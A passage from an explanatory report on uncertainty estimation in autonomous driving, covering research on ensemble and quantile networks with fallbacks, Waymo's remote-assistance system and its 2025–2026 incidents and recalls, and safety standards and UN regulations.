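The ensemble quantile network combines both ideas. Several quantile networks, each with a random prior, estimate the returns of every action, and the agent calculates two variances:

risk = variance across the quantiles, after averaging over the networks

ignorance = variance across the networks, after averaging over the quantiles

In the following invented example, three networks each estimate four quantiles. The limits are 2.25 for risk and 1 for ignorance, which correspond to standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.

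| Action | Quantiles, averaged over networks | Risk | Average return from each network | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −6, 6, 8, 8 | 34 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0.17 |
| Keep speed | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0, 3, 6 | 6 |

An ordinary agent would choose "go", because its average return is 4, compared with 3 for "keep speed". The networks give similar estimates for "go", but they all predict that it sometimes ends very badly, so it fails the limit on risk. For "keep speed", the networks predict a narrow range of outcomes on average, but their estimates of its return differ too much, so it fails the limit on ignorance. The published rule checks only the action with the highest average return. Since "go" fails, the truck stops.

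Exceeding either limit triggers the same fallback, but the remedies differ. More training reduces ignorance, while a better view of the road or a slower approach reduces risk.

Hoel and colleagues tested the method in dense traffic on 1,000 drives, averaging the results over five trained agents. The table gives the limits as standard deviations.

| Agent | Limit on risk | Limit on ignorance | Collisions | Average crossing time |
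|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-value network | – | – | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from the better network, before any check. With the risk limit at 1.5, adding the limit on ignorance removed the remaining collisions and added 1.7 seconds of delay. Tightening the risk limit to 1.0 instead also removed them, but added 23.9 seconds. This is good evidence for measuring risk and ignorance separately, although the difference between 0.3% and 0.0% is only about three collisions in 1,000 drives.

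Hoel and colleagues tested an ensemble with random priors but no quantiles in traffic outside the training conditions. The truck started close to the junction at 7 m/s, and they raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. Without a limit on uncertainty, collisions increased significantly with speed. A strict limit brought them down to almost zero, but often because the truck did not cross at all, so more drives timed out after 100 seconds.

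The fallback applied only if the truck could still stop before the junction by braking at 3 m/s². Otherwise, the truck followed the agent's own choice. At 15 m/s the truck needs 37.5 m to stop, so the fallback could not help with a danger that appeared closer than that. Hoel and colleagues made this exception because a truck that always stopped when uncertain could end up standing in the junction and cause more collisions.

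### Handing over to a rule-based driver

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a conventional planner as a fallback, which can complete the manoeuvre by itself instead of just stopping the car. The planner generates seven possible paths, predicts how other vehicles will move with a simple model, such as constant speed in a straight line, and takes the best-scoring path without a predicted collision. If no path is free, it brakes.

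The agent chooses from the same paths, using ten value networks trained on different samples of its experience. Its choice replaces the planner's only if it meets three conditions:

- Its average value across the networks is at least as high as that of the planner's choice.
- The share of networks that rate it above the planner's choice exceeds a threshold.
- Training has covered both choices a minimum number of times in similar states.

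For example, if seven of the ten networks rate the agent's path higher, the agent drives at a threshold of 50%, but the planner stays in control at 80%.

The test was a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights in the CARLA simulator. A drive failed if the car collided or stood still for five seconds. Over 300,000 frames of training, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%, and it did better than the planner alone at every stage. Without the handover to the planner, the agent did worse than the planner for about the first 120,000 steps, so the handover mattered most early in training, when using the agent alone would have been dangerous.

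The planner was not a very good driver, however. The combined system always beat it and started with a success rate of 67.2%, so the planner must have failed in about a third of its attempts or more. The success rate fell when the share of networks required for the agent to drive was raised above 40%, because the car then relied more often on the weaker planner. Requiring too many earlier training examples also made the results worse. More caution about the agent helps only if the fallback does better in the same situation.

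Zhou and colleagues describe the planner's performance as a guaranteed minimum, but the comparison between the two drivers relies on the agent's own networks, which may all overrate a dangerous path. Counting training examples adds some protection. The variance between networks was 0.005 in a case that training had covered 431 times and 0.017 in one it had never covered. However, it was 0.013 in a case covered 38 times, close to the figure for the unseen case, so variance alone would have been a poor guide to how much the agent had learned.

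### A safety margin that changes with confidence

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, correct the agent's steering and acceleration instead of replacing them. Their agent uses five quantile networks with random priors and maximises the average of the worst quarter of its returns. A separate rule then limits how fast the car can use up its safety margin, which depends on its distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road. In simplified form, the rule is

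next margin ≥ 90% of current margin − allowance

The allowance is positive when total uncertainty is low and negative when uncertainty is high. If the current margin is 100, an allowance of 5 lets it fall to 85 in one step, while an allowance of −5 lets it fall only to 95. The correction changes the agent's command only as much as needed to satisfy the rule.

Li and colleagues simulated a four-way junction without traffic lights. They compared two versions of the system with seven other reinforcement-learning methods, and also tested versions with parts removed. The table gives results for one of the two versions. A violation is a collision or a breach of the traffic rules, and a frozen drive is one in which the car stops making progress.

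| Method | Ordinary traffic: success / violation / frozen | Dense left turns: success / violation / frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (SAC) | 75.4% / 21.1% / 3.5% | 61.3% / 35.3% / 3.3% |
| Recovery policy above a risk threshold | 43.0% / 15.0% / 42.0% | 36.9% / 15.8% / 47.3% |
| Best rival method (USL) | 88.5% / 11.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 16.5% / 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues, no margin rule | 89.4% / 10.1% / 0.1% | 83.3% / 15.5% / 1.2% |
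| Li and colleagues, fixed margin rule | 9.2% / 4.6% / 86.2% | 8.5% / 3.4% / 88.1% |
| Li and colleagues, adaptive margin rule | 92.3% / 4.5% / 3.2% | 86.3% / 7.9% / 5.8% |

The fixed rule made the car freeze in most drives. Its low violation rate is misleading, because in ordinary traffic only 13.8% of drives did not freeze, and a third of those (4.6% of all drives) ended in a violation. The adaptive rule kept the car moving and roughly halved the violations compared with no rule. The fixed rule may have done badly partly because the car also used it during training, where freezing kept the agent from gathering varied experience.

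The adaptive rule is worrying because it gives a confidently wrong agent less protection than a fixed rule would. It relaxes the margin whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, which by design is most of the time. If the current margin is zero, an allowance of 5 lets it fall to −5, so a confident agent can enter the area that the rule is supposed to protect. That area includes a buffer, so entering it does not always mean a collision. The total also adds risk and ignorance together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

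### Asking an expert during training

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide when a learning agent should get help from an expert. The agent receives camera and lidar data and controls only the car's acceleration. The expert is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has direct access to the positions of all vehicles. The expert takes over when risk or ignorance is high compared with recent values. In the best version, the expert drove for five steps, and the agent then had to drive for at least five steps before the expert could take over again. Advice was available for half of the training.

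The tests used junctions absent from the training, with no expert to help. In fairly dense traffic, the success rate was 73.5% after training with advice and 67.0% for a quantile network trained without it. In the densest traffic, the rates were 60.7% and 55.3%. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and each method had only three training runs. Advice for a single step at a time brought almost no benefit, and making it available for 75% of the training gave worse results than no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test advice at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using uncertainty to time the advice.

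They also added a check for use after training, which stopped the car when risk exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. This raised the success rate to 76% in fairly dense traffic. However, this threshold is exceeded about 10% of the time in traffic similar to the validation set, and the check used only aleatoric uncertainty. The result therefore supports caution about risky traffic, but is not evidence that the agent could recognise something it had not learned.

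### From simulated traffic to real roads

The collision rates in these studies are useful for comparing methods, but they do not predict rates on real roads. In the 2021 junction tests, for example, Hoel and colleagues made the cars ignore the truck, even when it was in their way, to produce more collisions and clearer differences between agents. Real drivers usually brake, but they also make mistakes that the simulated drivers never make.

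Except in the study by Abouelazm and colleagues, the agents also received the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles within sensor view. A real agent depends on a perception system for this information. If that system misses a truck, as at Williston, the value networks will probably all rate driving on as safe, because their training included many empty roads. An uncertainty check on the agent's decisions therefore cannot replace one on its perception.

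Hoel, Zhou, Li, Abouelazm and their colleagues ran their tests in simulators, and none of them names a driving system in service that uses such a check, though a company could use one without publishing it. In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues write that a real application would probably need a separate safety layer underneath the agent, because it is hard to guarantee the safety of a learned policy. They suggest that the uncertainty estimate may be even more important for finding gaps in the training than for overruling the agent. A vehicle could record the situations in which its networks disagree, and engineers could add them to the simulator before training again.

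## Robotaxis in service: what an unsure vehicle does

Robotaxis already carry passengers on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading service in the United States. In February 2026 it had more than 3,000 vehicles in six cities and provided over 400,000 paid trips a week. Its system is Level 4, meaning that the vehicle does all the driving within a permitted area and must handle its own failures there. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, it has no operator on board who is supposed to take over. When the software is unsure, the vehicle can drive on, slow down, stop, or send a question to a person working remotely.

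### How a vehicle asks for help

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published the replies. Waymo's letter describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation and its software sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently drive on.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
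3. The agent reviews it and replies with a piece of information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle.
4. The vehicle's software checks the reply against current conditions and either uses it or rejects it.

Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Markey also asked for the worst case, which the letter does not include. Data typically takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way for the US centres and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines, so most of the wait must be the time a person needs to look and respond.

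While the software waits for an agent to reply, it keeps control of the vehicle and continues to make decisions. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. If the connection fails, the vehicle looks for a safe place to pull over. Agents do not watch vehicles for trouble, and they cannot steer them except with a tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training.

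The software therefore makes the final decision. This protects well against a bad path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist on it. It protects less well against false information, because the vehicle may have sent the question when its own sensor data was inconclusive.

The requests are also a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some come from vehicles that could have continued confidently, and others have nothing to do with driving, such as requests to check whether the cabin is clean.

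Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describe similar arrangements in their letters. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla goes further and lets remote operators control a vehicle directly, but only if it starts from a standstill and stays within speed and acceleration limits.

### How many people the answers take

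The number of staff a fleet needs depends on how often its vehicles send requests:

staff = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request / 60

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes a person one minute to answer. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, so the fleet needs about 17 people. If each vehicle sends a request every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. Both figures are minimums because they assume that requests arrive evenly. Seventeen people would be busy 98% of the time, so even a small cluster of requests would create a queue.

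Now suppose that each vehicle sends a request every five minutes instead of once an hour, while only 17 people are on duty. They can answer 17 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer about once every 59 minutes. If the vehicles had to stop until they got an answer, each would drive for five minutes and then stand still for about 54.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet that drove over four million miles a week. The actual rate of requests is confidential, but the staffing allows a rough upper limit. Seventy agents provide 70 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 705,600 minutes of work a week. If every answer took a minute and the agents did nothing else, they could answer at most one request for every 5.7 miles driven. Shorter answers would raise that limit, and time spent on other duties, such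 as arranging a tow after a collision, would lower it.

Staffing for the average number of questions works if the vehicles' difficulties are unrelated. A sofa on one street, for example, prompts questions only from the few vehicles that pass it. But the vehicles run much the same software, so a change across a whole city can make hundreds of them send the same question within minutes.

### Too many questions at once: the San Francisco power cut

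On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo vehicles stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle could also send a request to confirm that it was making the safest choice, and so many sent one that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the slow responses added to the congestion "in some cases", but names the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights as the main causes of the gridlock.

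By Waymo's own account, requests for confirmation caused some of the blockage. How much is unclear, because Waymo does not state how many vehicles stopped, how long they waited, or how many crossings failed compared with the 7,000 that succeeded. Some vehicles may have been stuck behind other traffic, and Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each vehicle separately.

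Two months after the power cut, Waymo wrote in its letter that the software settles most requests without an answer, but some vehicles evidently did need one during the power cut.

Many of these requests were probably false alarms. The vehicles already had the right rule for a dark signal, and Waymo describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days of service. A single false alarm delays a vehicle by a few seconds, but hundreds at once can block a city's streets, including to ambulances and fire engines.

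Waymo fixed this by giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This is better than just making them ask less often. One dark signal is ambiguous, because the lamp may have failed or something may be hiding it. A report that the whole district has no power removes most of the ambiguity.

Better information helps only in situations somebody anticipated. A more general remedy is to run fewer vehicles when questions to remote staff start to pile up. Waymo did this by pausing its service and directing vehicles to park. Zoox told Senator Edward Markey's office that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary.

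### School buses: a conflict of rules and a wrong answer

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo vehicles had passed its buses 19 times. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

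The vehicles had correctly identified the buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, describes vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had programmed its vehicles not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that the vehicle was in the bus's way, so the vehicle drove on.

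The mistake was therefore in the prediction and the ranking of two rules. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty about the object would correctly have been low. Uncertainty about what the bus would do next might have been higher, but a fixed rule against moving off while the stop arm is out solves the problem more directly. Waymo's fix changed the ranking so that staying stopped for the bus came first. The recall report does not mention any request to remote staff in these cases.

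The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, before filing the recall in December.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle passed another Austin school bus, but for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs the event from video. The vehicle, which had no passengers, was the first to stop for the bus, in daylight on a dry road. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.

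This is the clearest public example of a robotaxi responding to its own uncertainty. The vehicle stopped, identified the relevant fact and asked a human agent about it, as advocates of uncertainty estimates recommend. The agent's wrong answer then removed the protection that stopping and asking had provided. The NTSB is still investigating the case and has not yet determined why the agent answered wrongly.

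A planner could treat the agent's answer as evidence instead of as the truth. In an invented example, the vehicle's own estimate is a 90% probability that the bus has active signals, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

p(active signals | "No") = 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

A 16% chance of illegally passing a bus that is loading children is a good reason to keep waiting or to ask a second agent. If the vehicle's initial estimate had been 50%, the result would be 2%. This caution would sometimes keep a vehicle waiting after a correct "No", which would have made the San Francisco backlog worse. The calculation assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the vehicle's. If both depend on the same unclear image, they may be wrong together.

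The vehicle may have asked because it was unsure or as a routine check, and the probability it assigned to the signals being active is not public. If that probability was close to 100%, the software gave the agent's answer far too much weight. If it was close to 50%, the perception system had trouble detecting a school bus's signals in daylight.

More incidents followed, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also aims to establish what caused the later incidents. The remedy depends on the cause, because a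 better rule for staying stopped does not help if an agent tells the vehicle that there is nothing to stop for.

### Floodwater: a hazard detected and underrated

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the vehicle detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to radio station WDBO. Another empty Waymo vehicle had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

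The vehicle had the warning that the Tesla at Williston lacked, but its response was too weak. Slowing down is a sensible reaction to many uncertain hazards, as it was for Kahn and colleagues' robots, because it reduces the harm in a crash. But deep, moving water can carry away a slow car as well as a fast one. Slowing down gives the vehicle more time to measure the water, which helps only if it can still stop before entering.

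The expected-cost rule also favors stopping. With the penalties from the Tempe example, the vehicle should stop if the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1%. That chance was presumably higher for water the software had already flagged as potentially impassable. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so a designer might have preferred slowing down. The recall report does not explain the choice or mention a request for help.

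The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the vehicles could drive, without changing how they responded to water. The NTSB had recommended the same kind of restriction after the Williston crash. Such a restriction relies on somebody predicting where the water will be rather than on the vehicle's judgement. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because vehicles were entering flooded streets. The pause suggests that the April restrictions had not been enough.

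### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks were harder for Waymo's vehicles to recognise. In April 2026 the vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

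Waymo's new software, installed in June, makes a vehicle slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company also enabled remote staff to help more if a vehicle enters one. This is close to what McAllister and colleagues proposed, because the vehicle no longer has to be certain before it slows down. As in the junction example, this does not help if the software assigns the dangerous possibility almost no probability.

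On 5 November 2026 three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. The published accounts do not show whether the June software failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and responded wrongly.

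Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem it could not yet fully fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The vehicle had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. When that happens, a car needs to retain what it has just observed and drive more cautiously as that information ages.

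### Cameras that cannot see

In the San Antonio flood, the vehicle detected the hazard but misjudged it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a different problem, whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The inquiry followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system in use, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that requires a driver to supervise it.

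Glare and fog mainly cause aleatoric uncertainty. In these conditions, a car without radar or lidar to supply what the camera misses has to slow down or alert the driver. It must therefore distinguish an image of an empty road from one too washed out to show what is on the road. A network that only lists the objects it detects may output an empty list for both.

### What the companies keep to themselves

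Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving vehicle companies how often their vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. Waymo declined to say, calling the figures trade secrets. Aurora answered only that the frequency varies, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said such numbers were not comparable and could mislead. Markey's office said the replies showed a "stunning lack of transparency".

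The companies have a point that the rates at which vehicles ask for help are hard to compare. A vehicle that rarely asks may be competent or confidently wrong, and Waymo's vehicles ask some questions as a formality. This makes it more important to publish how a vehicle decides to ask. None of Markey's 14 questions covered how a vehicle measures its uncertainty, and the letters from Waymo, Aurora and Zoox do not state whether the software uses an ensemble, an anomaly score or something else, at what threshold it asks for help, or whether its confidence is well calibrated.

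Waymo's recall reports have the same gap, since they describe what the software concluded but give no probabilities. An outsider therefore cannot check whether the vehicles in the closed lanes were unsure and drove on anyway, or were confidently wrong. Engineers would have to fix the planner in the first case and the perception system in the second. The Austin vehicle's question about the bus is unusual because it shows what the software was trying to confirm, though not how unsure it was.

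### Set against human drivers

Waymo's crash record is much better than these recalls might suggest. The company told Senator Edward Markey's office that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter.

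These are the company's own comparisons, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it chooses as the benchmark. NPR cites outside analyses, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. It seems likely that the vehicles are considerably safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

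But crash rates hardly register the events described here. The vehicles that passed school buses in Austin and the ones that blocked junctions in San Francisco did not hit anyone, and the vehicle in the creek was empty. A crash rate is also an average over millions of ordinary miles, which can hide very poor performance in rare situations. Suppose a robotaxi is ten times as safe as a human driver on all but one mile in 10,000, and 100 times as dangerous on that one. If the human crash rate is the same everywhere and counts as 1, the robotaxi's is

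0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.11

The company could still truthfully report 89% fewer crashes. Without the dangerous miles, the figure would be 90%, a difference too small to notice. The reduction would shrink if those miles became more common, for example because the service expanded into cities that flood more often.

A fairer test of the school-bus incidents would compare how often robotaxis and human drivers pass a stopped bus, as a share of the times they meet one. Austin's school district recorded thousands of such violations in the 2025–26 school year, most of them by human drivers (School Bus Fleet, 2026), and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the December recall, but the recall report does not include them.

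## Standards and safety cases: where uncertainty becomes a written requirement

McAllister and colleagues called recognising unfamiliar contexts a crucial safety requirement. Engineers use "requirement" more narrowly, to mean a written condition that a product either meets or fails. These conditions appear in standards, which companies usually adopt voluntarily, and in regulations, which have legal force.

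Rules for automated driving could require a vehicle to detect situations it can't handle, and let the manufacturer choose the method. They could also be narrower and require the vehicle's networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty, for example with an ensemble. The main standards and regulations are much closer to the broader approach. A car might satisfy a broad rule without estimating epistemic uncertainty, by comparing its camera and radar data or checking a map to see whether it is on a suitable road.

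### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. The Williston crash involved no such malfunction. The Tesla's system was not designed to recognise crossing traffic.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when the specification leaves something out, or when a part works as built but does not perform well enough. The standard provides a framework for arguing that no unreasonable risk remains, with guidance on design, testing and monitoring in service.

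The standard therefore covers unfamiliar situations. But *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found that the 2019 version had no strict criteria for out-of-distribution inputs or uncertainty. Manufacturers had to consider scenarios they had not planned for, but had no test to show whether they had done enough. ISO is preparing a second edition to replace the 2022 text, and it was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

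UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for safety. An uncertainty estimate can be part of the evidence, but the developer still has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe.

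### Guidance on AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI directly. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

The main text includes a section on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on choosing metrics and thresholds. Specific techniques are in an annex. In ISO's draft of August 2024, the annex has headings for out-of-distribution data and for "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification". The annex is "informative", which in ISO documents means it gives guidance but contains no requirements.

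*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that detects traffic signs and lists many of its mandatory requirements. Manufacturers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI's errors and provide an argument that these measures are effective. They must also report any part of the input range in which the AI does not meet its safety requirements. Engineers can meet this reporting requirement during development, without the network itself having to detect such inputs on the road.

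In Hawkins's example, the network must meet three targets for stop signs:

- It detects a sign on the planned path in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 m.
- It reports no sign in more than 99% of the images without one, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins converts these targets into a minimum score that the network must reach, including in rain, fog and glare. None of the targets involves an uncertainty estimate. The example does include a check that can reject an image before it reaches the network if it is too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This check mainly addresses aleatoric uncertainty and would accept a sharp picture of an unfamiliar sign.

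The test data have the same gap. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a system meant for the United Kingdom, and the developers remove the signs that British roads do not have. They could easily have used those signs to test how the network responds to something it has never learned. Hawkins notes that his example does not cover every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so a complete safety argument could still include such a test.

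On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two parts of a full standard on AI safety in vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, and a rule on uncertainty estimates would fit there. In June 2026 ISO also began a technical report, which DIN lists as the project *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Agreed metrics would help, because a requirement is hard to enforce if each manufacturer measures uncertainty differently.

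### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in two votes. One was on a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 members can accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, the members that took part voted unanimously. The other vote was on a matching Global Technical Regulation, under a separate agreement with a partly different membership.

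The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them do.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the other main duties in the Global Technical Regulation on its page *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a March session that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

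Siddartha Khastgir points out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the rules are also neutral about technology. A June proposal to amend the Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, concerns how a manufacturer describes its system's response to failures, such as switching to a fallback, using redundant parts or withdrawing automated driving. A fallback is useful only if something triggers it, so the manufacturer has to explain how the vehicle detects trouble. An ensemble or a second sensor could provide the trigger. The proposal would also make manufacturers document the limitations of their simulation tools, which matters for uncertainty estimates because much of the evidence for them comes from simulators.

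In March 2026 China submitted a paper to the UN discussions, *Uncertainty Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles*, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the working documents. China also told the January session that its national regulation builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. A narrow rule on uncertainty estimation could therefore appear first in one country's law, or in the UN's separate guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide, which was still in draft in the summer of 2026.

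### Using an uncertainty estimate to detect faults

Aravantinos and Schlicht, who both worked in the car industry (Schlicht at Volkswagen), complained in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020) that researchers often justify uncertainty estimates by appealing to safety without explaining the connection. They quoted Kendall and Gal as an example, and set out to explain the connection in the terms of ISO 26262.

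Their starting point is that only a whole vehicle can be safe or unsafe. Engineers first identify what the vehicle could do that would hurt someone. They then set safety goals, graded from A to D by how much rigour each one needs, and derive requirements for the parts. If careful design and testing cannot make a failure rare enough, engineers add a mechanism that responds to the failure while the vehicle is running. Designing one takes three steps:

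1. List the faults that matter. "Missed object" is too vague, because missing a pedestrian may be far more dangerous than missing a bin. A useful list has entries such as "pedestrian missed" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian".
2. Find a way to detect each fault while the vehicle is driving.
3. Decide how the vehicle reacts to each detection.

An uncertainty estimate can do the detecting. A fault is either present or absent, so the estimate becomes useful only when a threshold turns it into an alarm. Engineers can then calculate what ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage:

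coverage = faults that trigger an alarm / all faults

In Michelmore and colleagues' first steering test, for example, coverage was 81%, meaning the chosen threshold caught that share of the images with unsafe predictions.

Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this more promising than trying to prove that the uncertainty values are correct. If two networks both recognise a pedestrian, one with 10% uncertainty and the other with 30%, nothing in the data shows which value is right. Statisticians would repeat the experiment and look at the spread of results, but a network gives the same answer each time it processes the same image. Dropout and ensembles create a spread artificially, but that spread is not guaranteed to match the network's real chance of being wrong. Human annotators could mark blurred edges around objects, which would help check aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty.

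Coverage avoids these problems but doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that sounds an alarm for every image has a coverage of 100%. Coverage therefore needs a second measure alongside it, such as Henne and colleagues' remaining accuracy rate, which measures how often the system is both confident and right.

Aravantinos and Schlicht also defend measuring a failure rate for software. Ordinary software fails systematically, so the same input always produces the same error, and engineers fix the error instead of counting how often it occurs. A neural network is software too, but moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change its output unpredictably, which makes its errors resemble random hardware failures in this respect.

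Network errors only partly resemble hardware failures. A worn-out chip usually affects one car, whereas a network that mistakes a white trailer for sky will do so in every car that runs it. The network's failure rate can also change as soon as the mix of objects differs from the mix used to measure it.

### Matching measures to weaknesses

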